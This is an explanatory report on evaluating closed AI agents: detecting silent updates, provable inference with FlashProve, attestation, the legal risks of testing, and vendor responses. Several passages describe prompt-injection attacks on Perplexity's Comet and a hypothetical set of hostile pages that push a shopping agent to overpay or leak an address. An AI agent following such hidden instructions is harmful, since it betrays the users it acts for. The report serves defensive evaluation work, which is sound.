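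Some changes affect only rare inputs. If a change affects one request in 1,000, a random set of 25 probes has only about a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. This is less of a problem for changes to the weights, which tend to affect many kinds of input. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on code and could detect the difference in its Wikipedia continuations. But an updated safety filter may not affect ordinary requests. To detect that kind of change, the evaluator needs probes close to the filter's boundary, which are also the most likely to get an account flagged.

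An agent may also behave differently because a website or another part of its environment has changed. None of the detection experiments described here tested a full commercial agent with its tools. Evaluators can use saved copies of websites to help keep the environment fixed, and they can compare only the agent's first action, before differences build up. But this comparison would miss a fault that appears only late in a long session, as when Claude Code lost its reasoning after an idle hour.

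The grader can change too, especially if it is another vendor's closed model. *Who Drifted* (2026) tries to separate changes in an automated grader from changes in the system it grades. As a simple precaution, evaluators can have the current grader rescore a saved batch of old responses. If the scores have changed, the grader is at least part of the explanation.

### Different outputs, a different model or a worse product

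A positive test shows that the outputs differ, sometimes for a trivial reason. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on a Hugging Face service, Model Equality Testing flagged a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each response. After the team put it back, the test flagged a difference only 21% of the time.

The same model can also produce different outputs when its instructions change. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of models they knew had stayed the same. When they made large changes to GPT-6 Sol's settings, such as adding a persona to the system prompt, the test detected a difference in every audit. This sensitivity is useful for monitoring the whole served system, but it means the test can't show that the vendor replaced the model.

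To show that the model itself differs, an outsider needs other evidence, such as a trusted copy, a public changelog, an admission by the vendor or some form of cryptographic proof. Vendors may not help. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

A different model may also be no worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of Llama endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart they scored on a coding test. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the compressed Llama-3-70B scored 33.2% on a set of hard science questions and the original scored 29.6%, though the difference is probably noise or a quirk of the test.

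To find out whether the product got worse, the evaluator still has to run the tasks that customers care about. A cheap daily probe can show when those runs are worth paying for. The evaluator then needs only about 290 runs after an alarm, rather than 800 every day, but must already have another 290 on file from before the change for comparison.

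## Can a vendor prove which model produced an answer?

In principle, a vendor can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that those particular weights produced a given response. Statistical tests of outputs can show at most that something has changed. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters, but it is still too slow and too limited to cover a commercial agent's work.

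### Committing to the weights

The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. The code binds the vendor to those weights, because nobody knows a practical way to find different weights that produce the same code. It also keeps the weights secret, because nobody can work them out from the code.

Commitments often rely on hashes, the kind of code that Replicate computes from its deployed files. *NanoZK* (2026), a proof system for language models, uses a Merkle tree of hashes. The vendor hashes each piece of the weights, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats this until one code, the root, remains. The vendor can later show that a piece belongs under the published root by supplying only one extra code for each level of the tree, or about 20 codes for a million pieces.

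Hashing a system prompt needs more care, because an outsider could guess the text, hash the guess and compare the hashes. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

A vendor could commit to one model and answer customers with another, so each response needs its own proof that the committed model produced it.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

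A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, 2026). Here the statement is that the committed weights produce a certain output from a certain input.

The person checking the proof doesn't have to repeat the model's work, because a random check can expose a wrong calculation much more cheaply. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a vendor asserts that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 64 billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether

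*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

This check takes about 48 million multiplications. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Systems like FlashProve apply random checks to a committed record of the whole calculation and mask the numbers so the checker learns nothing about the weights.

The vendor must commit to the record before it learns which checks it will face. To avoid a live exchange with every customer, the vendor's software derives the checks from a hash of the record. A dishonest vendor could keep altering the record until it got checks it could pass, so designers make the chance of success on each attempt extremely small.

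### How FlashProve works

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the output. It could also help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Evaluators could use it to establish a chain of custody, as Pogorelec (2026) suggests in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

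The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. The test shows that the method works at this scale, though it isn't needed for Maverick, because anyone can download that model's weights and rerun a response.

Committing to Maverick's weights takes about 39 minutes, and the commitment then covers up to roughly 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for a successor, suggests the limit likely exists because each proof reveals a small part of the same encoded weights, and someone could eventually collect enough parts to reconstruct them. A busy vendor would therefore have to renew its commitment often and prove each time that the new commitment contains the same weights. Otherwise, customers could not tell a renewal from a new model.

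FlashProve creates the proofs after the model has answered, when all the tokens are known, so the prover can process them together instead of one at a time. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so the prover's work depends on the roughly 17 billion parameters in use rather than all 400 billion. The prover loads the weights one section at a time, so it needs only one Nvidia H100 data center chip and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

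### What a proof costs

FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 when it handles many requests together. According to the project's performance guide, cited in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), a batch of 24 requests ran at 111 tokens per second and took nearly four minutes. A single request ran at only 17 tokens per second.

The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs no graphics chip. The customer also downloads a 6.5 MB file once for each commitment.

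Pogorelec reports that proving took about 72 times as much H100 time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Song reports 71 to 93 times as much as prefill, the stage in which a server processes text it already has. Generating new text usually takes more chip time per token than prefill, so the ratio is probably lower when proving is compared with producing a full answer.

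The computation needed for these proofs would be prohibitive for all of a vendor's traffic but reasonable for an evaluation. Proofs for 500 test requests of 1,024 tokens each would occupy one H100 for about 78 minutes. The evaluator would download 9.4 GB and could check all the proofs in about two hours and 20 minutes.

A vendor could also prove a random sample of its ordinary responses. Suppose it secretly answers 50 of a customer's 500 requests with a cheaper model, and each response has a 1% chance of being selected. The chance of catching at least one substitution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If the vendor substitutes all 500, the chance is over 99%. This works only if the vendor commits to each response before it learns which ones are selected, and if refusing to provide a proof counts as a failure.

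*AViD Workshop 2026* describes earlier proof methods as many orders of magnitude slower than inference, but reports that research groups have narrowed the gap over the past two years. FlashProve can handle up to 1,024 tokens. A rival system that the company Attestable announced in August 2026 can handle about 16,000, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

### Where the proof and the product differ

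FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because its random checks need exact equality. Commercial servers use rounded decimals, so an honest vendor's server might choose a different token from the whole-number version, especially in a long response. The vendor could not then prove that a genuine answer came from its model. It could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers, but that would change how its product runs.

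FlashProve also requires the software either to choose the most likely token every time or to make its random choices from a fixed seed, a starting number that lets someone repeat them. A vendor free to choose the seed could try several and keep the answer it liked best. Finally, the model's design has to be public, including details that closed vendors often keep secret.

The FlashProve team wrote its security proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, although the fast verifier and the slower Lean verifier agreed on every test proof. The prover has no such formal checking. A bug in the prover might leak information about the weights, but it should not make a false proof pass, since the verifier would reject it.

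With FlashProve-Next, Song tries to remove several of these limits. The system works with the server's ordinary rounded arithmetic and accepts small errors within published bounds. Its commitment covers hidden prompts and the sampling rule as well as the weights. In one test on Qwen3-0.6B, a model several hundred times smaller than Maverick, it accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including one with compressed weights and one with an altered system prompt.

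That system is also slow. Proving one response from the small model took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating it. To reduce computation, FlashProve-Next checks random samples of the calculation, and with the default settings a vendor could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. This is a serious weakness for an agent, because changing one token in a tool call could send a payment to the wrong account. Lowering that threshold from 50% to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much computation per proof and still not protect every token.

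### Trusting a chip, or trusting a label

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside a secure processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, along with the weights if the vendor includes them, and signs the hash with that key. An evaluator checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one.

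The evaluator must trust that the manufacturer protects its keys and writes sound firmware, and that the chip resists attacks that extract secrets from clues such as timing. Someone also has to inspect the software that the expected hash identifies. Otherwise, the evaluator learns only whether the same unknown software is still running, though even this would expose many silent updates. The signed statement must also be tied to the customer's connection, or the vendor could attest one server and answer from another.

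Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which attestation reduced an H100's throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Song also notes that the method works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic was serving some Claude requests from TPUs in August 2025, so attesting only the Nvidia servers would not have covered those requests.

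The simplest option is for the vendor to return a version identifier, either a model name or a configuration code, with every response. The evaluator has to trust the vendor completely to report it accurately. A vendor can sign the identifier together with the response, but Song objects that such a receipt is only "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

That objection is good if the vendor is lying. But the best-documented silent updates involved bugs and unannounced changes rather than false labels, and honest identifiers could have revealed many of them. In February 2026, the Codex user saw a name in a log and discovered the switch to an older model. A signature would also make it hard for a vendor to later deny what it had reported.

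| Method | Whom or what the evaluator must trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier, signed or unsigned | The vendor | Close to nothing |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the software | 2.9% to 15.4% of throughput on an H100 |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the verifier's code | About 72 to 94 times the chip time of inference |
| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography, the verifier's code and the chosen error limits | About 103 times the response time on a small model |

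### What a proof about weights would miss in an agent

The agent that compares three suppliers' prices might call its model 30 times, and each call can include the whole conversation so far. The tool descriptions alone could exceed FlashProve's 1,024-token limit. Even without that limit, proving every call would cover only one part of the served system.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's weights in April 2025, responses from the new version would have failed a check against the old commitment. A check of the weights alone would not have detected the prompt edit two days later or the three changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, because none of these altered the weights.

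A vendor could commit to the other parts as well, but each commitment leaves something unproved.

| Part | What the vendor could commit to | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The exact text and templates | Whether the instructions are safe |
| Router | The routing rule and the models it can choose | Whether the information it used about an account was correct |
| Safeguard filters | Each filter's weights and thresholds | Whether the filter ran, unless the vendor proves that too |
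| Harness | The code and settings | Whether the server ran that code, unless a secure processor attests it |
| Tools and websites | A hash of every result the model received | Whether the website really returned that result |

Song's system doesn't guarantee that tool results are true, and its guarantees don't cover outside classifiers or the models that summarize long conversations. A vendor could give each of those models its own commitment and proofs, but this would take more computation. For multi-step work, FlashProve-Next links each turn to the previous one with a hash, so the vendor can't change an earlier turn undetected if the customer has kept the latest hash.

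Committing to these parts without the proofs takes very little effort. If a vendor published a new code whenever it edited the system prompt, outsiders would learn the date of the edit without learning the text. The vendor could later show the text to an invited evaluator, who could confirm that it matched the code. Attackers would learn that a filter had changed but not how. Evaluators would still have to trust the vendor to be honest about what it ran.

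### Connecting the proof to an evaluation

A valid proof also doesn't show that anyone evaluated the committed model. Meta submitted a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena in 2025, and a vendor could similarly commit to one model for evaluators and another for customers. To rule this out, the vendor would have to publish its commitments in a dated public log that nobody can rewrite. The evaluator would get proofs for the test responses and print the commitment codes in the report. Customers could then check their own responses against the same codes.

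The vendor would also need to identify, with each response, the commitments that applied to it, including those for any fallback model or filter. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard did this, even without proof.

The committed model might also be weaker than its size suggests. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a vendor fills a nominally large model with weights that make much of the calculation trivial. The proofs would still be valid, because every response would come from the committed weights. Valid proofs also wouldn't rule out a model that helps users build weapons, so evaluators would still have to test how the model behaves.

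## What do terms of service and the law forbid?

An evaluator who tests a closed agent without permission may well break the vendor's terms of service, but is much less likely to break the law. Vendors write their terms broadly enough to forbid many ordinary test methods. Since 2020, US courts have made it harder to treat a violation of terms of service as a computer crime. Agents complicate this because they also act on other companies' websites, which have their own terms.

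### What the vendors' terms restrict

Vendors usually have different terms for consumers, businesses and sometimes schools, plus a usage policy that covers everyone. They revise these documents often, so evaluators should save a copy of the version they accepted.

| What an evaluator might do | Terms that restrict it |
|---|---|
| Bypass safeguards | OpenAI's business terms (a version from June 2025 or earlier); OpenAI's *Education Terms* (undated); Anthropic's Usage Policy (September 2025); Google's Terms of Service (May 2024) |
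| Reverse engineer the product | The same two OpenAI documents; Anthropic's consumer terms (undated); Anthropic's business terms, as a government reseller reproduces them (undated) |
| Automate access | OpenAI's education terms; an archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms |
| Transfer API keys or get around usage limits | OpenAI's business terms |
| Return through another account after a ban | Anthropic's Usage Policy |
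| Use the product to build a competitor | The OpenAI and Anthropic terms above; Google's terms restrict using its AI output to develop AI models |

OpenAI's business customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Google's terms forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read), except in Google's own testing programs. Anthropic's policy prohibits both when the aim is to produce harmful output, unless Anthropic has authorized it beforehand. An evaluator can ask an agent for something dangerous and record the refusal without bypassing any safeguard. The terms most clearly forbid trying to get past the refusal, which would test how well the safeguards work under attack.

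The ban on reverse engineering is harder to apply. OpenAI's education terms prohibit attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. Giving an agent a task and grading the result doesn't fit that description, but trying to extract the hidden system prompt probably does. The change-detection methods described earlier fall between these two cases, and a vendor could object most easily to those designed to identify the model behind a name.

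The archived Anthropic terms allow automated access only through an API key or with explicit permission, which pushes evaluators to test the API instead of the product customers use. Using many accounts to detect a partial rollout is also risky, because OpenAI's business terms forbid configuring the service to avoid usage limits. An evaluator might have trouble showing that the extra accounts had another purpose.

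None of the restrictions in the table forbids publishing test results. Some software companies do forbid it, through a term often called a DeWitt clause. The name comes from David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database benchmark embarrassed Oracle in the 1980s. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, including performance assessments. A laboratory that signs up as a business may not have this protection.

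### What a vendor can do about a breach

The vendor's easiest response is to close the evaluator's account, because it doesn't need a court's permission and may not have to explain much. If the evaluator is partway through a month of repeated tests, the closure can end the study.

A vendor can also sue for breach of contract. It would have to show that the evaluator accepted the terms and broke them. To recover much money, it would normally also have to prove a loss, which could be difficult if the evaluator sent a few hundred prompts and paid for them. But an evaluator could win the case and still spend more on lawyers than on the study.

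Contract claims can succeed even when hacking claims fail, as in LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an order that let hiQ keep copying, because the copying probably did not violate federal hacking law. That November, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. An academic running a small test would probably face a much smaller claim, because hiQ sold products based on the data.

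### When a broken term becomes computer misuse

The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a company suing over unauthorized access must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded the access they had, and obtained information. The company must also prove that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

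Researchers worried for years that violating a website's terms could count as unauthorized access, a federal crime under the CFAA. A group that included Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan sued the government over this in 2016. Some of them wanted to test job websites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates held that violating a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. He then dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime under that reading. The decision came from a trial court, so it does not bind other courts.

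The Supreme Court narrowed the law for the whole country in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that this did not exceed authorized access. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, people exceed their access when they enter files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted areas for a forbidden purpose.

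Under that test, a paying customer who types a hostile prompt into an agent's ordinary text box is probably in an area they may enter. A prompt that made the agent return another customer's files would be much closer to hacking. The agent's hidden instructions are a harder case, because the vendor keeps them from customers but sends them to the same model that customers are allowed to prompt. *Van Buren* doesn't settle this, because the Court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers can put an area off limits or whether contracts and policies can too.

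An evaluator who opens a new account after a ban takes a much greater legal risk than one who breaks a term without having been warned. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a website's terms was not enough for liability under the CFAA. But it held Power Ventures liable because the company had kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and had worked around Facebook's attempt to block it.

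The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy reduces the criminal risk further. It directs federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. It also rules out charges based only on a breach of a website's terms. A careful prompt-injection test fits the definition. A test for political bias, or for how often a shopping agent overpays, is not obviously security research, but it is also less likely to involve unauthorized access. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop vendors from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

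### Whether a safeguard is a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. The software behind an agent is probably a copyrighted work, so researchers have worried that a vendor might claim that its account checks or safety filters are such measures and that a jailbreak illegally gets around them.

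Damages can be large because a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without proof of actual loss. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses after a recommendation from the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has authorized the research. It is of little use to an evaluator without the vendor's authorization, because a closed agent runs on the vendor's servers.

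In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups asked for an exemption for research on generative AI. The original petition, from Jonathan Weiss, concerned bias. Supporters wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful or untrustworthy behavior, and argued that fear of legal action was discouraging useful work. The Justice Department's computer crime section also supported protecting good-faith AI research. Opponents, including groups representing copyright owners, argued that the request was too broad and the evidence for it thin.

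The Register recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed that advice. The Register took the researchers' concerns seriously but concluded that section 1201 was not the main source of their problems. Vendors controlled the platforms, so they could refuse, suspend or ban researchers with or without an exemption. The Register also doubted that much of the work researchers described, such as entering prompts into a system they were allowed to use, counted as circumvention.

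The refusal therefore left researchers without the protection they had asked for, but with a helpful official analysis, which courts don't have to follow. A later ruling on a different kind of barrier also gives researchers some support. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a section 1201 claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt files, which website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from parts of a site. A vendor would have a somewhat better argument about a safety filter, because the filter blocks some outputs, while a robots.txt file is only a request. Exemptions from the 2024 round last until October 2027, when the next round is due to end.

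### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 restricts researchers more. A person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. The offense requires no minimum loss and carries up to two years in prison. Parliament passed the Act without a defense for good-faith research. An evaluator who had read a clause against automated access would find it harder to deny knowing that the vendor objected, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

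A 2013 European Union directive on attacks against information systems sets a narrower minimum. It requires member states to criminalize unauthorized access that bypasses a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under its preamble, a breach of terms of service should not be the only basis for criminal liability. National laws may go further. It remains unclear whether an AI safety filter counts as a security measure.

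EU copyright law also lets a lawful user of a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, even if a contract forbids it. This could help someone studying an agent's downloaded app or browser. It probably doesn't help with the model and safeguards, because customers never receive a copy of them.

### When the agent visits another company's site

An agent that shops, books or posts has to use websites its vendor doesn't own, so an evaluator can follow all the vendor's rules and still break a retailer's rules.

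Amazon's terms prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar extraction tools", according to The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*. Amazon objected to Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose AI assistant can search for products and buy them from a customer's Amazon account. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon's complaint alleges Perplexity released a version that got past the barrier within 24 hours. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome user.

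Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping agent in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026) explains that a customer's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused access. The Ninth Circuit paused the order on March 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

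On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the order, and its reasoning depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon in the usual way. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others explained in a brief that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and Rijo reports that the court found this consistent with both companies' descriptions.

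The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an agent.

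The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had warned in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law could apply to researchers and journalists. Like Comet, many of their tools work through accounts that users have volunteered. The ruling helps people who build such tools but is less reassuring for people who run them. If the user is the one accessing the website, then in an agent test that person is the evaluator. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. The court did not answer this question, but it said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

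The court limited its decision to this agent, this website and the meaning of "access". The result might differ for an agent that runs in a cloud browser, because the vendor's own servers would request the pages. Contract and other non-hacking claims remain possible.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. The case was then back before the trial court, with the emphasis on contract law. Any evidence that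 Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly would weaken the basis of the August ruling.

That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said before the block that Muse cannot see passwords. Such a block is a practical problem for evaluators as well as a legal one, because Muse could fail every Amazon task in a test regardless of how well it shops.

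### Five hundred shopping tasks

Suppose a researcher in California subscribes to a shopping agent and writes a script that gives it 500 tasks. In 400 of them, the agent shops at real online stores. In the other 100, it visits pages the researcher built, which contain hidden instructions to choose an overpriced product or send the customer's address to a stranger. The researcher then publishes the success rates and transcripts.

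Running the script may break the vendor's terms if they restrict automated access, as the archived Anthropic terms do. The vendor would probably close the account. It could also bring a contract claim, but that is unlikely. Under *Van Buren*, automating a service that the researcher has paid to use doesn't look like hacking, although the footnote leaves some doubt. Entering the tasks by hand would avoid the problem and is feasible, though it would take about 42 hours at five minutes per task. Using the API might also comply, but it wouldn't test the product itself.

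The 400 store visits make the stores' terms relevant too. If the agent works like Comet, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the researcher is the one accessing each store. A store that bans agents could close the researcher's account or claim breach of contract. A hacking claim would be more plausible if the researcher continued after being blocked or warned. The store would still have to show at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the reasonable cost of investigating and responding. Fake orders would make matters worse, because staff might pack and ship them. The researcher can stop each task before payment and leave out any store that has told agents to keep away.

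The hostile pages are the clearest breach of the vendor's terms, because they are meant to get past the agent's safeguards. The researcher owns the pages, so no third-party website owner can object. The pages' text still reaches the vendor's servers, and the CFAA separately prohibits knowingly sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorization. Text that persuades an agent to pick an expensive blender does not damage a computer, but text that makes it delete files on the vendor's server might. It is safer to use a made-up address, a payment card with no money on it, and pages that other people's agents cannot reach.

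A vendor could also argue that each hostile page circumvented a digital lock. If a court agreed and counted 100 separate acts, the damages under section 1201 could range from $20,000 to $250,000. The Copyright Office's analysis makes this outcome unlikely. However, the Office was discussing prompts that researchers enter themselves, and a court might not treat instructions hidden in a web page the same way.

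Publishing the success rates is probably the safest step. A vendor suing for defamation in the United States would have to show that the results were false, so saved records are a good defense. The transcripts need more care because they may contain personal information or product photographs that belong to the stores. Releasing the hostile pages as a ready-made attack kit would also be risky, because Section 1201 separately bans distributing circumvention tools, and the exemptions granted every three years don't apply to that ban. The researcher could describe the attack in the report and share the working pages privately with the vendor and with other evaluators who want to check the result.

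## How do vendors respond to unwelcome tests?

When an outsider publishes an unwelcome finding about an AI system, the vendor usually does not publicly attribute any change to it. Some vendors fix the fault. Others dispute the method, reply that the product has since changed, close the tester's account, cut off access or go to court.

### How often companies publicly act on a finding

Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count vendors' responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety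 hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's preset criteria for significant risk.

The team found no company response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. It counted a response only if the company documented a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly credited the finding. Governments did little more than companies. The team documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

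The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. If a company quietly patched a flaw after an evaluator's email, the finding would still be among the 154. A company might also leave out the credit because it had already planned the change, or say little about a new filter to avoid helping attackers. And because the sample consists of published reports, it leaves out any flaw that an evaluator reported privately and the vendor fixed before anyone wrote about it. The 86% could also understate the share of flaws left unfixed, because a mitigation only had to be documented to count, and some of the 25 documented ones may not have worked.

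### Fixes that worked in part

Perplexity's Comet browser shows how hard it can be to tell whether a fix has worked. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet's assistant did not distinguish a web page's text from the user's instructions. Hidden text on a page could therefore instruct the agent to access the user's other accounts.

According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave reported a flaw in Comet to Perplexity on July 25, and Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later. Brave retested Comet on July 28 and found the fix incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that Perplexity had patched the flaw, so Brave published its findings on August 20. Brave then tested again, found that this kind of attack could still work, and added a correction to its post.

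Perplexity responded quickly, and Brave had a commercial interest in the result. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser* points out that Brave's own assistant faces similar security problems. But Brave corrected its post when its earlier conclusion proved too generous to Perplexity. In October it found another way to attack Comet, through the browser's screenshot feature, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. An attacker can word a hidden instruction in endless ways, so a fix can stop every example in the report and still miss others.

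A fix can also reach only some of the places where people use a product. In January 2026, people were using xAI's Grok to remove clothing from photos of real women. When Fortune (2026) asked about new restrictions, an X representative said they were "looking into" them, while xAI sent an automated reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that X announced technical measures against the images on January 14.

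Nine reporters then tried the chatbot themselves and found that Grok still made such images at times, even after they warned it that the people shown did not consent (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). Grok's public account on X, however, was no longer producing them in such large numbers (Irish Examiner, *Grok still produces sexualized images*). Someone who had retested only the public account might have concluded that the fix had worked.

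### Disputes over the method

In November 2025 the browser security company SquareX announced that Comet contained a poorly documented interface that could run commands on a customer's computer without asking permission. An attacker would first have to take over one of Comet's built-in extensions or Perplexity's web domain. For its demonstration, SquareX manually installed a fake extension and used it to launch ransomware.

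Perplexity called SquareX's report of a vulnerability in its Comet browser "fake security research", according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*. Perplexity argued that the attack needed a great deal of human help, or a rogue employee with access to its production systems. SquareX replied that the demonstration was meant to show how much power the interface had, and that other routes would need less help from the user. Perplexity also said users had to confirm each command, while SquareX said its researchers never saw a confirmation prompt. SquareX said it got no answer to its bug report. Perplexity said it could not open the report and that SquareX had ignored its requests for access.

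Perplexity nevertheless blocked the attack as what it called a precaution. TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"* reports that SquareX called this a silent update and said outside researchers had already replicated the attack. That replication matters because the demonstration would have failed on the updated browser whichever company was right about the original. SquareX also worried that Perplexity could turn the interface back on without telling users, since the company had not publicly documented the change when Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* appeared.

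A vendor may also accept that a behavior occurred but deny that it matters. The security firm LayerX found that a malicious link could make Comet's assistant send a user's data to an attacker. According to PPC Land, Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked the reports "not applicable".

OpenAI raised a more substantial objection to a study of ChatGPT Health, its chatbot for medical questions. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios and checked how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care. It understated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told patients with impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical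 Triage* (2026) calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

OpenAI welcomed the research but said that ChatGPT Health is meant for longer conversations, in which people add details as they answer follow-up questions. Digital Health Insights reports that the researchers acknowledged this design but noted that their scenarios gave the chatbot standardized, clearly written information. Follow-up questions could bring out a missing symptom, but a frightened patient may describe symptoms much less clearly than a doctor writing a scenario. Running the same 60 cases as conversations, with someone answering the chatbot's questions from a fixed script, would show whether OpenAI's objection explains the result.

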